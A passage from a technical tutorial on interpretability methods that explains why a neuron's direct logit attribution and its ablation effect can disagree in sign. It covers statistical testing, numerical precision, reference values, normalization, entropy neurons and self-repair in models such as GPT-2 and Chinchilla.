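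A paired bootstrap can test whether a neuron's mean direct logit attribution and mean ablation effect have opposite signs. The researcher draws prompts with replacement to make a new sample of the same size, keeps each prompt's two values together, and computes both means. Repeating this several thousand times gives a 95% interval for each mean. The neuron passes the test if one interval lies entirely above zero and the other entirely below. Under zero ablation, the same resamples also give an interval for the indirect effect.

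The bootstrap should resample templates instead of single prompts. A template is a sentence pattern, such as "The [noun] near the [noun]", that is filled with different words. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) scored the connections in GPT-2 small separately for each of 1,000 verb-agreement prompts and compared the sets of most important connections. The prompts fell into two groups according to their templates, and the sets overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between groups. A thousand prompts from a few templates therefore provide far fewer than a thousand independent observations.

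The cost can be large. Suppose that the $\sigma$ of 0.1 in the example has two parts: a standard deviation of 0.05 between the means of different templates and about 0.087 between prompts within a template. If a researcher draws 100 prompts from each of ten templates, the variance of the overall mean is

$$\frac{0.05^2}{10} + \frac{0.087^2}{1000} \approx 0.00026,$$

and the probability of a wrong sign is about 27%, compared with 0.08% for 1,000 independent prompts. Those 1,000 prompts carry about as much information as 39 independent ones. Adding more prompts per template would barely help, and adding templates would. Ten is also few for a bootstrap, which tends to give intervals that are too narrow when it has only a handful of groups to resample. Even a good interval for the mean can hide templates with opposite signs, which a later section discusses.

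When many neurons are tested, some will look like mismatches by chance. If 10,000 neurons have a clearly positive DLA and an ablation effect of exactly zero, a two-sided 5% test will produce about 250 false mismatches. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure keeps the expected share of false results among those accepted below a chosen level $q$, say 5%. Each neuron gets one p-value, the larger of its p-values for DLA and for the ablation effect, because both signs have to hold. The researcher sorts the $m$ neurons by p-value, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th p-value is at most $qk/m$, and accepts the first $k$. For the 353,280 neurons in the negation survey, a mismatch would need a p-value below about $1.4 \times 10^{-7}$ to be accepted alone, and a bootstrap would need millions of resamples to estimate a p-value that small. It is more practical to shortlist neurons on one set of prompts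 and run the full test on the shortlist with another set.

Mismatches should be retested on new prompts anyway, because picking the most extreme estimates from a survey favors those with large errors. Among the 10,000 neurons with a true effect of +0.01, each measured on 50 prompts, the most negative estimate would be around −0.044 if the errors were independent. It would look like the best mismatch in the survey, but its negative sign would be entirely due to noise. A new sample of 50 prompts would still give the wrong sign 24% of the time, so the retest should use more than 50. The Phi-4 head's small ablation effect also disappeared when it was measured again. To support a claim about plural subjects in general, the new prompts should also use new templates.

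With enough prompts, almost any nonzero effect becomes statistically significant, even one that is probably too small to be worth explaining. An effect of 0.01, for example, changes the ratio of the probabilities of "are" and "is" by only 1%. To exclude such effects, a researcher can set a minimum effect size before looking at the results, say 0.05 for both measurements, and count a mismatch only if one interval lies entirely above 0.05 and the other entirely below −0.05.

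### Numerical checks

Rounding can also produce a wrong sign, even on a single prompt. Large models often run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with about eight significant binary digits. Between 16 and 32, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 0.125 apart. If a program stores the logits of "are" and "is" in this format and both are around 20, it cannot represent a change of −0.1 in either. Suppose ablation lowers "are" by 0.05 and "is" by 0.02, for a true effect of +0.03. If only the smaller change crosses a rounding boundary, the measured effect is −0.125. In 32-bit arithmetic, the spacing in the same range is about 0.000002.

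The remedy is to repeat both runs for every shortlisted neuron with the whole forward pass in 32-bit precision, because converting only the final logits does not recover digits already lost to rounding. A neuron drops off the list if the sign of its measured effect changes with the precision.

Another useful check is to replace the neuron's activation with its own clean value, which should have an effect of exactly zero. If it doesn't, either the code is changing something besides the activation or the hardware is adding numbers in a different order on each run. In the second case, an effect smaller than the spread of results over several repetitions can't be distinguished from noise. The higher-precision run is still needed if the effect is zero, because two identical runs round identically and so can't rule out rounding error in the real ablation.

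The derivation in the previous section gives one more check. For a neuron in the last MLP block, zero ablation with the final scale held fixed must give exactly the DLA, so any difference in sign or size means the code has a bug. A common bug is leaving the normalization gain out of the unembedding. The output measure can also cause problems. Wu and colleagues ran into numerical problems with KL divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The logit difference avoids at least those problems.

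### How repeatable neuron readings are

No study seems to have repeated a comparison of DLA and ablation signs on new prompts. The closest evidence concerns activations and lists of important neurons.

*Calibrated concept profiles* (Wilam, 2026) measures how the neurons of OpenCoder-1.5B, a model trained on code, respond to 188 elements of Python. For the `for` loop, one set of prompts contains loops, and a control set contains the word "for" in other places, such as comments. A neuron's reading is its mean activation on the loops minus its mean on the controls, divided by the spread of its activations on ordinary code. Wilam built the prompts from eight basic structures per element, called cores, and filled in names and surrounding code at the rates found in real programs. Wilam then generated all the prompts a second time, with the same cores and new surroundings, and used the disagreement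 between the two versions as a unit of noise.

The twins agreed closely, with a median cosine similarity of 0.986 between their readings over all 147,456 neurons, where 1 would mean identical patterns. For 31 elements that Wilam checked more closely, a median of 56 of the 720 prompts was enough to come within 0.99 of the full result. Shuffling the labels of the loop and control prompts gave far smaller readings, so the agreement does not come from the arithmetic. For the `for` loop, the published figures imply a typical reading of about 0.65 of a neuron's ordinary spread and a typical disagreement of about 0.12. A strongly responding neuron would therefore almost always keep its sign in a new draw, but one with a reading near 0.1 might not.

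This is encouraging for DLA, which varies only with the activation and the scale $s$, but it is weak evidence about ablation effects. Wilam found that the noise unit is too small to use for intervals, because the twins share their cores. He resampled the cores instead, as one would resample templates, but for 33 of the 188 elements the intervals were still too narrow by a factor of more than 1.5. Changing the mix of surroundings moved the readings by a median of 2.34 noise units, so the choice of prompts mattered more than sampling noise. Anyone reporting a neuron's sign should therefore state which prompts the claim covers. All of these results come from one model and one programming language.

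Lists of important neurons vary much more from example to example than lists of attention heads and MLP blocks. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, used two gradient-based attribution methods to pick out the top 10% of units for each of 1,000 examples per task, across six tasks and five models. They then collected the units that appeared for at least half of the examples. When the units were attention heads and whole MLP blocks, this common set covered a median of 89% of each example's list with one method and 78% with the other. When the units were single neurons, it covered 3.9% and 4.5%.

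The neurons that matter for one prompt are mostly different from those that matter for the next, even within a task. For a sign test, this suggests that many neurons have an effect near zero on most prompts and a large one on a few. That makes $\sigma$ large compared with $\delta$, and the normal approximation needs more prompts to become accurate. Plotting the effect on each prompt would show this pattern, which a mean would hide. The few neurons that do recur are more than noise, though. Li and Subramani zeroed them on 200 separate examples per task. Zeroing a task's own neurons lowered accuracy on that task by 27 to 29 percentage points more than zeroing other tasks' neurons did on average. The exception was the name-completion task, where zeroing its neurons left accuracy unchanged.

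Lists can overlap little even when the measurements are good, because a small change in scores can greatly change a ranking with a sharp cutoff. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) argues that discovery methods can return structurally different circuits (sets of connected components) that implement the same computation. The gradient scores are also approximate. At neuron level, for example, the two methods' lists for the same task shared only about 16% of their combined members. None of these results concerns the sign of an exact ablation effect, but they make it risky to assume that a sign found on one prompt holds for the whole task.

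### When removing neurons seems to help

A surprising sign can be hard to confirm, as *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* shows. Griffiths and Musolesi (2026) trained four small language models, with 0.4 to 57 million parameters in their transformer layers. They looked for neurons whose activations distinguish a sentence's Agent, the one who performs the action, from other roles. They zeroed these neurons' weights, fine-tuned each model to answer questions about sentences, and scored its answers about Agents. From the smallest model to the largest, the scores changed by −2.9, −1.9, +1.9 and +14.4 percentage points. Removing "Agent neurons" appeared to make the two larger models better at finding Agents, which is a negative ablation effect in the convention used here.

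The changes in the middle are tiny. The published scores all fit whole numbers of questions out of 104, which would be the Agent share of a 500-question test set. If that is right, −1.9 and +1.9 are two questions each, so the two models with opposite signs differ by only four answers in how much they changed. The +14.4 would be a rise from 10 correct answers to 25, which chance in the choice of questions would not often produce. But each figure comes from a single fine-tuning run, and a different random seed might give a different result. The starting score of about 10% is also very low for a model that reaches 66% on the full benchmark, which leaves a lot of room for an accidental improvement.

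Griffiths and Musolesi repeated the experiment on two established model families, with five seeds each, this time without retraining after zeroing the neurons.

| Model | Change in Agent score (points, ± standard deviation over seeds) |
|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | −9.4 ± 2.1 |
| GPT-2, 355 million | −0.8 ± 0.7 |
| Pythia, 70 million | −8.3 ± 1.3 |
| Pythia, 160 million | −1.5 ± 1.1 |
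| Pythia, 410 million | +0.5 ± 1.5 |

Zeroing random neurons changed the scores by less than half a point on average, so the large drops in the smallest models are specific to the chosen neurons. The harm from removing them clearly shrinks as the models grow, but these numbers don't support the paper's claim, made in places, that the reversal of sign replicates. The one positive value, +0.5, is well within the variation between seeds. The two experiments also measure different things, because fine-tuning after the removal means the rest of the model can learn to compensate for the missing neurons.

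Neither experiment included DLA, and both removed whole groups of neurons at once, so even a well-confirmed improvement would not have shown a sign mismatch in a single neuron.

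## Sign changes caused by the reference value, the output measure or normalization

A sign mismatch that persists across many new prompts can still come from how a researcher set up the two measurements. DLA measures the activation relative to zero, expresses its effect in logits, holds the final normalization scale fixed and covers only the last token position. If an ablation differs on any of these points, the signs can disagree even for a neuron that responds to a single feature and is in the last MLP block, where no later layer can counteract its effect.

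### The reference value

DLA measures the neuron's contribution relative to zero activation, while mean ablation measures it relative to the neuron's mean activation. Suppose $(w \cdot u)/s = 2$, the activation on this prompt is 0.2 and the mean is 0.5. DLA is +0.4. Mean ablation raises the activation from 0.2 to 0.5, which adds 0.6 to the lead of "are", so the direct part of the ablation effect is −0.6. The neuron increases the lead of "are" on this prompt, but by less than it does on average.

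With $k = (w \cdot u)/s$, DLA is $ak$ and, as noted earlier, the direct part of the ablation effect is $(a - a_{\text{ref}})k$. Their product is $a(a - a_{\text{ref}})k^2$, so when $k$ is nonzero, they have opposite signs exactly when $a$ lies strictly between zero and the reference value, whatever the size and sign of the weights. Zero ablation never meets this condition because its reference value is zero. Resample ablation meets it whenever the neuron's activation has the same sign on both prompts but a larger magnitude on the prompt that supplies the reference value.

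The condition could hold on most prompts for neurons that rarely fire strongly. For example, a neuron with the same $k$ might have an activation of 0.1 on 90% of prompts and 4.1 on the rest, giving a mean of 0.5. DLA is positive on every prompt, but the direct part of the mean-ablation effect is −0.8 on the 90% and +7.2 on the other 10%. These effects average to exactly zero because deviations from a mean always cancel over the dataset used to compute it, provided $s$ stays about the same. For a neuron in the last block, averaging mean-ablation effects over that dataset therefore gives almost no information about which way the neuron pushes. Averaging over a subset, such as the prompts with plural subjects, is informative.

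Replacing $a$ with $a - a_{\text{ref}}$ in the DLA formula repairs the comparison. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) similarly splits an attention head's output into an average over prompts and a deviation that depends on the input. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. The study used zero ablation because it examined what happens when a group of heads is completely off. A researcher studying what information the neuron passes to later components about a particular prompt has more reason to use mean ablation.

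### Evidence that the reference matters

*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared two ways of ablating the 1% of units most responsive to each of many grammatical phenomena: setting them to zero and setting them to their mean activation at the end of grammatical sentences. The accuracy drops from the two methods correlated at 0.988 to 0.999 in five models, including Llama and Mistral, but at 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2. Mean activations were around 0.0001 or less in the five models, while GPT-2's were often significantly different from zero. We would expect this pattern if the methods disagree because the mean differs from zero, but the experiment measured accuracy after ablating groups of units, not the sign of any single unit's effect.

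Two proposals from 2024 tried to find a better reference value than zero or the mean. One of them, *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024), points out that ablation deletes what the component computed about the input and can also insert a misleading value that later layers treat as real information, which the paper calls spoofing. Its method, optimal ablation, replaces the component's output with the constant that keeps the model's predictions closest to the original on average. Li and Janson prove that no replacement chosen independently of the input can do less damage.

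On the name-completion task in GPT-2 small, optimal ablation of the median attention head or MLP block did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. By the argument for optimal ablation, most of what the usual methods measure there is spoofing. Damage counts any movement away from the original predictions and has no sign, so these figures don't show how often changing the reference value reverses an effect. The optimal constant is itself a reference value, and a neuron whose activation lies between it and zero will still show a mismatch in sign.

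Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, proposed peak ablation, which replaces a neuron's activation with its most frequent value. They suspected that most neurons have a resting value, usually near zero, and depart from it when a relevant feature appears. When they ablated a random half of the attention neurons in Mistral 7B, the model's accuracy at predicting the next token fell from 60.1% to 51.3% with the peak value, 49.7% with the mean and 48.0% with zero. With resampling from random or generated text, accuracy fell to between 18% and 27%. In a vision model, peak, mean and zero ablation did not differ significantly.

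The experiment did not cover MLP neurons, but peak ablation suits the rarely firing neuron above. The neuron's peak is 0.1, so peak ablation would have no direct effect on 90% of prompts and a positive direct effect on the rest, and the mismatches would disappear.

The choice of reference value does not always change the result. In *Beyond Importance* (2026), the first MLP block of GPT-2 small ranked top for factual recall under both zero and mean ablation, and the two components of most interest kept the signs of their scores. Those scores compare deleting a component with swapping in its activation from another prompt, so their signs are not the signs of ablation effects. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) found that removing a set of important components gave results within seven points of one another whether the replacement values were zero, mean or resampled. When the experiment kept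 those components and replaced everything else, the model's prediction stayed the same in 33% of cases with zero, 5% with the mean and 3% with resampling. Zeroing everything else also deletes the components that lower the target's logit, so that logit can end up higher than in the intact model. Ablating one neuron is closer to removing the important components than to replacing everything else, but ablating a large set of neurons could cause the same distortion.

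### Negative activations

Some studies label neurons from their write vectors alone: if $w$ points toward "are", the neuron "promotes are". The label has the wrong sign whenever the activation is negative. Activations never fall below about −0.17 with GELU, a common nonlinear function, but they have no such limit in gated neurons, the kind that multiplies two results together. In the version called SwiGLU, used in Llama, the activation is

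$$a = \text{Swish}(x_{\text{gate}}) \cdot x_{\text{in}},$$

where $x_{\text{gate}}$ and $x_{\text{in}}$ are the neuron's two dot products, and Swish leaves large positive inputs almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost zero. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, point out that strong activations can have either sign, because $x_{\text{in}}$ can. If Swish gives 2 and $x_{\text{in}}$ is 1.5, the activation is 3. If $x_{\text{in}}$ is −1.5, the activation is −3 and the neuron subtracts its write vector. With $k = 0.1$, its DLA is +0.3 on the first prompt and −0.3 on the second.

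Gerstner and Schütze also note that reversing both the write vector and the weights that produce $x_{\text{in}}$ leaves the neuron's behaviour unchanged. The sign of a gated neuron's write vector is therefore arbitrary, and the same neuron could get opposite labels in two models that compute the same function. DLA avoids this problem because the activation and $w \cdot u$ both change sign, so their product stays the same. If a researcher labels the second case "promotes are" and zero ablation gives −0.3, the apparent mismatch disappears once the activation is included.

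Swish also dips slightly below zero, to about −0.28, so a slightly negative gate reverses the sign of the activation again. In *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax*, Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) tested whether these negative values matter or are only a by-product of a smooth function chosen because it trains well. In Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B, they picked neurons whose gate inputs were distributed far from a bell curve, and set those inputs to zero whenever they were negative. Since Swish of zero is zero, this zero-ablates each neuron only at the tokens where its gate is negative.

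Doing this to 2% of the neurons in each layer doubled the perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) of Llama and Mistral, and doing it to 5% doubled Qwen's. With 1%, all three models became clearly worse at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. As a control, Kong and colleagues did the same to the most ordinary neurons, using enough of them (between 20% and 50%) to raise perplexity equally. The models' ability to judge grammar then stayed largely intact. In Llama, the control did more harm on eight other tests, raising the error rate by about 11 points on average, compared with 4 for the selected neurons.

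So negative gate values have a real effect in at least some neurons. The activation at those tokens may be positive or negative, depending on $x_{\text{in}}$, and the experiment did not separate the two cases. Still, the result makes it risky to round small negative values up to zero when computing DLA.

### The output measure

Three common output measures are the target's logit, the logit difference and the target's log-probability. The same ablation can move them in different directions. Suppose a model has only three tokens, "are", "is" and "have", with logits of 2, 0 and 2. The final scale is fixed, and neurons E and F in the last block each add the following amounts to the logits.

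| Neuron | Adds to "are" | Adds to "is" | Adds to "have" | Effect on logit of "are" | Effect on logit difference | Effect on log-probability of "are" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0.2 | 0 | 1.0 | +0.2 | +0.2 | −0.28 |
| F | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 | +0.2 | −0.3 | +0.08 |

Neuron E raises the logit of "are" relative to "is" but raises "have" much more, so "are" becomes more probable without it. Neuron F raises "is" more than "are" but raises both relative to "have", and "are" becomes less probable without it. Computing DLA for the logit difference between "are" and "is" but measuring ablation by the log-probability of "are" would therefore give a sign mismatch for both neurons, even though there are no later components to cause one.

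DLA is exact for a logit or a logit difference when the scale is fixed. It has no exact version for log-probability, because softmax is nonlinear and involves every token in the vocabulary. Researchers who want to compare an ablation's sign with DLA's should therefore measure both on the same logit difference. Accuracy is an even worse choice because, as *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) notes, accuracy near its ceiling can hide shifts in confidence that don't change the predicted token.

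The negation study from the first section contains a real example. The researchers asked Gemma 3-12B-IT pairs of questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?", and looked at cases where the model changed its answer, for example from "Madrid" to "Paris". They chose 256 neurons whose activations change under negation in a way that favours the new answer, and doubled those changes. If a neuron's activation was 1.0 for the original question and 1.4 for the negated one, they set it to 1.8.

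This widened the new answer's lead over the old one by 7.20 nats, the unit of natural logarithms. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* also reports that the old answer's log-probability fell by 8.26 nats, while that of the new answer, "Paris", fell by 1.06. The larger activations therefore favour "Paris" if we measure the gap between the two answers, but work against it if we measure only its own log-probability. Other answers must have gained the probability that both lost.

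The two measures agreed in the opposite experiment, which returned the same neurons to their values for the original question. The old answer gained 4.05 nats and the new one lost 2.47. So the new answer became less probable both when the researchers removed the neurons' response to negation and when they doubled it. The sign measured by removing a neuron's activation doesn't necessarily predict the effect of amplifying it, even when the output measure stays the same. The study changed 256 neurons together, so it doesn't show how often this happens for a single neuron.

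### The final rescaling

Even with zero ablation and a logit difference, DLA and ablation can disagree in sign for a neuron in the last MLP block, because removing its output changes the root mean square $s$. Suppose the residual stream's dot product with $u$ is 10 and $s$ is 10, for a logit difference of 1. The neuron contributes 0.2 to the dot product, so its DLA is $0.2/10 = +0.02$. Without the neuron, the dot product is 9.8 and $s$ falls to 9.5. The logit difference rises to $9.8/9.5 \approx 1.03$, so the ablation effect is about −0.03.

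The neuron's direct contribution slightly favors "are", but the neuron also increases the norm of the residual stream, so normalization shrinks every logit difference more. When the target is ahead and DLA is positive, ablation gives the opposite sign if removing the neuron reduces the normalization scale by a larger percentage than it reduces the dot product. In the example, the scale falls by 5% and the dot product by 2%.

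A 5% reduction is large for a single neuron. If the neuron's term is perpendicular to the rest of the residual stream, it has to be 31% as long as the whole stream to cause that reduction. A much smaller reduction can reverse the sign for a neuron with a tiny DLA. If the neuron accounts for 0.01% of the dot product, a perpendicular term 1.4% as long as the stream is enough. Reversals from normalization should therefore be most common among neurons with long write vectors and small direct contributions.

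Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured the error caused by fixing the scale for attention heads in GPT-2 small. For 1,000 passages, they computed each head's contribution to the right token's logit with the scale fixed, then found the true effect by subtracting the head's output from the final sum and recomputing the scale. On average, the two differed by 49% of the size of the true effect, with a 95% interval from 30% to 66%. In a version of the model they fine-tuned to use a constant scale at every layer, the error was exactly zero, which follows from the algebra.

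Baroni and colleagues found much larger errors than one would guess from Chinchilla, where Lieberum and colleagues saw the scale barely change. The models differ greatly in size, and Baroni and colleagues used a single logit, which includes a component shared by all tokens. Rescaling affects that component too, while a logit difference cancels it. Baroni and colleagues also measured the size of the errors, not how many reversed a sign. The same rescaling accounts for part of self-repair, the subject of the next section.

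Some models, such as Gemma 3, also rescale the output of each MLP block before adding it to the residual stream. The negation study included that step when it translated neuron activations into vocabulary scores, using the learned gains and the scale from the unmodified run. Leaving out the gains can reverse the sign of DLA, because the gains stretch some coordinates of the write vector more than others and so change its direction. Ablating one neuron also changes the scale for every other neuron in its block, which is another reason DLA and ablation can disagree, even in the last block.

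### Entropy neurons

Some neurons seem to act almost entirely through the final scale. Researchers had found neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 with unusually long write vectors that barely affect any logit directly. This was puzzling because training penalizes large weights and should have shrunk these vectors if they did nothing. The neurons were named entropy neurons because they change the entropy of the output, which is how evenly the model spreads probability over tokens.

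Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) worked out the mechanism in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*. GPT-2 small's unembedding acts on 768-dimensional vectors but almost erases about a dozen directions. The entropy neurons write almost exclusively into those directions. Their output increases the residual stream's norm without favouring any token, so the final LayerNorm divides by a larger number and all the differences between logits shrink.

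To test this, Stolfo and colleagues replaced each neuron's activation with its mean over 25,600 tokens of web text. They measured the change in the model's loss twice, once letting the normalization scale adjust and once holding it at its original value. For 100 random neurons, the two changes did not differ significantly. For six entropy neurons, the change was much smaller with the scale held fixed, in some cases a small fraction of the change when the scale could adjust. They remark that DLA could easily miss this mechanism. They also found similar neurons in other models, including Llama 2 7B.

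Those measurements average absolute changes in loss, so they show the size of an effect but not its sign. To find the sign for one neuron, the researchers capped its activation at its mean. The loss fell slightly on tokens that GPT-2 small already predicted correctly and rose on tokens where the model was confidently wrong. Measured by the correct token's log-probability, the neuron's ablation effect is negative in the first case and positive in the second, so the neuron acts as a hedge. On repeated text, where the model becomes very confident, capping the neuron reduced the entropy by up to 70%.

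The formula for the logit difference leads to the same conclusion. Dividing by a larger scale pulls every difference toward zero, which lowers the target's logit difference when the target is ahead and raises it when the target is behind. An entropy neuron also has a small DLA, positive or negative. If that DLA keeps the same sign across both kinds of prompt and the rescaling outweighs it, the neuron must show a mismatch on one of them. This result is derived from the formula, and Stolfo and colleagues did not compare the signs. But it makes entropy neurons the clearest case of a repeatable mismatch that needs neither a later layer nor a second feature.

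Later work supports the mechanism. Baroni and colleagues found the same three top entropy neurons in GPT-2 medium and in their version without LayerNorm. Ablating them raised the loss in the original model but had no effect in the version without LayerNorm. This difference may not be due entirely to removing LayerNorm, because ordinary fine-tuning that kept LayerNorm also weakened these neurons. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) studied directions found by a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into simpler parts. Among the directions that the unembedding nearly erases, some strongly changed the output's entropy, apparently through the final normalization, and others had almost no effect.

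*Context Copying Modulation* (2025) investigates the role of entropy neurons when a prompt contradicts what a model learned in training. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) compares models before and after the training that turns them into assistants. It finds mostly the same entropy neurons in both, so these neurons do not explain why the two versions differ in confidence.

### The position and place of the ablation

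"The parents" and "The parents near the school" both take the verb "are". Suppose that in the longer prompt, zeroing the neuron at the last token, "school", lowers the lead of "are" over "is" by 0.2, as DLA predicts. Zeroing it at "parents" raises the lead by 0.5, because attention heads carry its output from there to components that favour "is". If the effects add up, zeroing the neuron at every position raises the lead by 0.3, which contradicts the sign of DLA's prediction. Zeroing it only at "school" removes the disagreement.

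The negation study avoided this by changing activations only at the last token of the prompt. However, it scored whole answers, which may be several tokens long, while DLA at the end of the prompt applies only to the first answer token. The reference value also depends on position. A mean over all tokens in a dataset can be quite different from a mean over final tokens, and the activation might lie between one of these means and zero but not between the other and zero.

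An ablation's measured effect also depends on where in the block it is applied. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* compared two ways of zeroing an attention head on a copying task. The correct way zeroes the head's output before the block multiplies all the heads' outputs by a matrix that mixes them. The other, which is a natural way to write the code, acts after that multiplication and so removes part of every head's output. The two sets of effects had a correlation of 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. The equivalent error for neurons is to overwrite a coordinate of the MLP block's output instead of a hidden activation.

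### Settings to match

Before comparing signs, a researcher should check that both measurements use the same:

- **Activation:** the hidden activation that multiplies the write vector, with its actual sign on the prompt.
- **Position:** the last token only.
- **Reference value:** zero for both, or $a - a_{\text{ref}}$ in place of $a$ in DLA.
- **Output:** the same logit difference, with the same target and competitor and the same order of subtraction.
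- **Scale:** the clean run's value for the final normalization and for any normalization directly after the MLP block.

Testing the last setting, normalization, takes one more ablation run with the normalization scales held fixed. If the sign now agrees with DLA, normalization caused the mismatch. If all five settings match and the signs still differ, the difference must come from later attention and MLP blocks.

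## Later components that erase or oppose a neuron's output

The two-neuron example showed that a neuron with only one feature can have a sign mismatch if later components respond strongly enough to its output. Some kinds of response are more likely than others to reverse the sign.

The response is the amount by which later components together raise the logit difference when a researcher zeroes the neuron. It equals the neuron's indirect effect with its sign flipped. If the response exceeds 100% of the neuron's DLA, the neuron's total effect has the opposite sign from its DLA. For the example neuron, the response is 0.3, or 150% of its DLA.

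This kind of response is called self-repair. In one form, erasure, a later component reads the neuron's output and writes its negative, so zeroing the neuron leaves nothing to erase. In another, a backup component does little while the neuron is active and takes over when it is missing. Complete erasure and perfect replacement are both responses of 100%, which bring the ablation effect to zero. The sign reverses only if the erasing component removes more than the neuron wrote or the backup's replacement is stronger than the original.

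A counterweight lowers the target logit when the neuron raises it, and lowers it less when the neuron weakens. It doesn't have to write the neuron's own vector back, so its strength need not match the neuron's DLA. Neuron B in the earlier example is a counterweight. On one prompt, its opposition to the target fell by 0.8 when neuron A, whose DLA was only 0.3, went to zero.

McGrath and colleagues illustrate the difference between erasure and backup with a toy network whose output is $x + f$, where an early component writes $x$ and a later one writes $f$. With erasure, $f = -x$, so the output is always zero. With backup, $f$ is zero unless $x$ is ablated, in which case $f$ equals the missing value. Ablating the early component therefore does not change the output of either network. To tell the two apart, a researcher has to look at what the later component writes in the unmodified run.

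### Erasure in a four-layer model

In *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023) found a clear case of erasure in GELU-4L, a small four-layer transformer. They measured how much of each component's output $b$ remained in the residual stream $r$ at later points, using $(r \cdot b)/|b|^2$, which is 1 when all of $b$ remains and 0 when none does.

For one attention head in layer 0, the measure stayed near 1 until layer 2, where it fell to 0.12. Six of the eight heads in layer 2 wrote in the direction opposite to the early head's output, and together they removed a median of 90.7% of it. To test whether this erasure depended on the early head, Janiak and colleagues subtracted its output from the part of the input that determines what the layer 2 heads write. The measure then stayed at 0.91, so most of the erasure depends on the early head.

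Janiak and colleagues also compared the early head's direct logit attribution (DLA) with the DLA of the response it caused in the erasing heads, using the model's top two predictions at each position as target and competitor. The correlation was −0.70, and the best-fitting line had a slope of −0.61. If the response cancelled 61% of a DLA of +0.2, the ablation effect would be about +0.08, which has the same sign. But in a quarter of cases the erasing heads removed at least 113% of the early head's output, which could reverse its contribution if all of that removal depended on the early head. Janiak and colleagues did not count reversals.

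Their best-known experiment tests whether a head with a large DLA is necessarily using information from the prompt. They picked four tokens that the early head's output tends to promote and wrote prompts for which those tokens were the right continuation. For example, after "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model gives "bottom" a higher logit than "top", and DLA attributes part of that difference to the early head. When they replaced the head's input with 300 different unrelated texts, its DLA stayed about the same. The DLA of the heads that had scored highest on these prompts changed a great deal under the same test.

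Janiak and colleagues conclude that the early head does not directly contribute to these predictions, despite its DLA. This test differs slightly from the evidence for erasure. If a head writes nearly the same thing on every prompt, the replacement would leave its DLA unchanged whether or not a later component erased its output. Using $a - a_{\text{ref}}$ in place of $a$, as in the previous section, would bring such a head's direct effect close to zero. So the example shows two separate ways DLA can mislead, in one head of one small model and on prompts chosen to bring them out.

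### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues studied how later layers respond to ablation in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, using 1,209 factual prompts. They ablated one attention or MLP layer at a time by substituting activations from 15 other prompts, and compared every later layer's direct contribution to the top token before and after.

*The Hydra Effect* reports that when an attention layer that strongly supported the answer was ablated, a later attention layer increased its support, while most of the others hardly changed. The paper calls this the Hydra effect. Late MLP layers lowered the logit of the top token in the unmodified model, and they lowered it less after the ablation. The balance between the two kinds of response shifted with depth, and for ablations at layer 23 of 32, almost all of the response came from MLP layers. A layer's direct effect also predicted the response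 to its removal best at that depth, where a linear fit explained 92% of the variance.

In the middle layers, the combined response restored about 70% of the lost logit, and the fitted slope was below 100% at every layer after the 13th. At 70%, a DLA of +0.2 becomes an ablation effect of +0.06, so the average response in this model shrinks ablation effects but does not reverse them. The example neuron's 150% would be more than twice the typical response, though single neurons could behave differently from whole layers.

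An earlier guess was that models learn redundancy from dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of the network. The Chinchilla model shows this redundancy but was trained without dropout, so dropout is not necessary for it.

### Repair of single attention heads

Rushing and Nanda studied single heads on ordinary text rather than whole layers on factual prompts. They resample-ablated every attention head of Pythia-1B on a million tokens of its training data and repeated the experiment on other models. On average, many heads in later layers had ablation effects with the same sign as their DLA but smaller in magnitude.

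The relation was much less consistent on individual tokens. For four heads in Pythia-410M, Rushing and Nanda plotted DLA against the change in the correct token's logit after ablation on 5,000 tokens. Later components' responses were far smaller than DLA on some tokens and large enough on others to cause the sign mismatches mentioned in the first section. At least one head had substantial direct effects but no clear relation between the two measurements.

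Some of this scatter may come from the method. The replacement activation came from unrelated text, and its direct effect is near zero on average but not on every token. For convenience, Rushing and Nanda plotted DLA instead of the exact change in direct effect, so this variation adds to the scatter.

Rushing and Nanda also traced part of the response to single neurons in the last MLP block. For a head just before that block in Pythia-160M, the most responsive neuron usually had a negative DLA in the unmodified run and a less negative one after the ablation. They call this anti-erasure. In their illustration, one component adds $x$ to a logit and a later component subtracts $0.7x$ in response, so zeroing the early component lowers the logit by only $0.3x$.

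A few neurons can account for much of this offsetting. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per block, the most responsive neuron offset at least 10% of one head's direct effect in more than 40% of cases. The most responsive neurons varied from token to token. For the Pythia-160M head, Rushing and Nanda listed the ten most responsive neurons on each token, and no neuron made the list on more than 16% of tokens. Many other neurons changed slightly, some in each direction, and their changes largely cancelled out.

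### Copy suppression

The best-understood opposing component is an attention head in layer 10 of GPT-2 small. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier components tend to predict "love" again because it has already appeared. The head attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which raises the probability of the right answer, "war". *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) shows that suppressing such repeats is most of what the head does.

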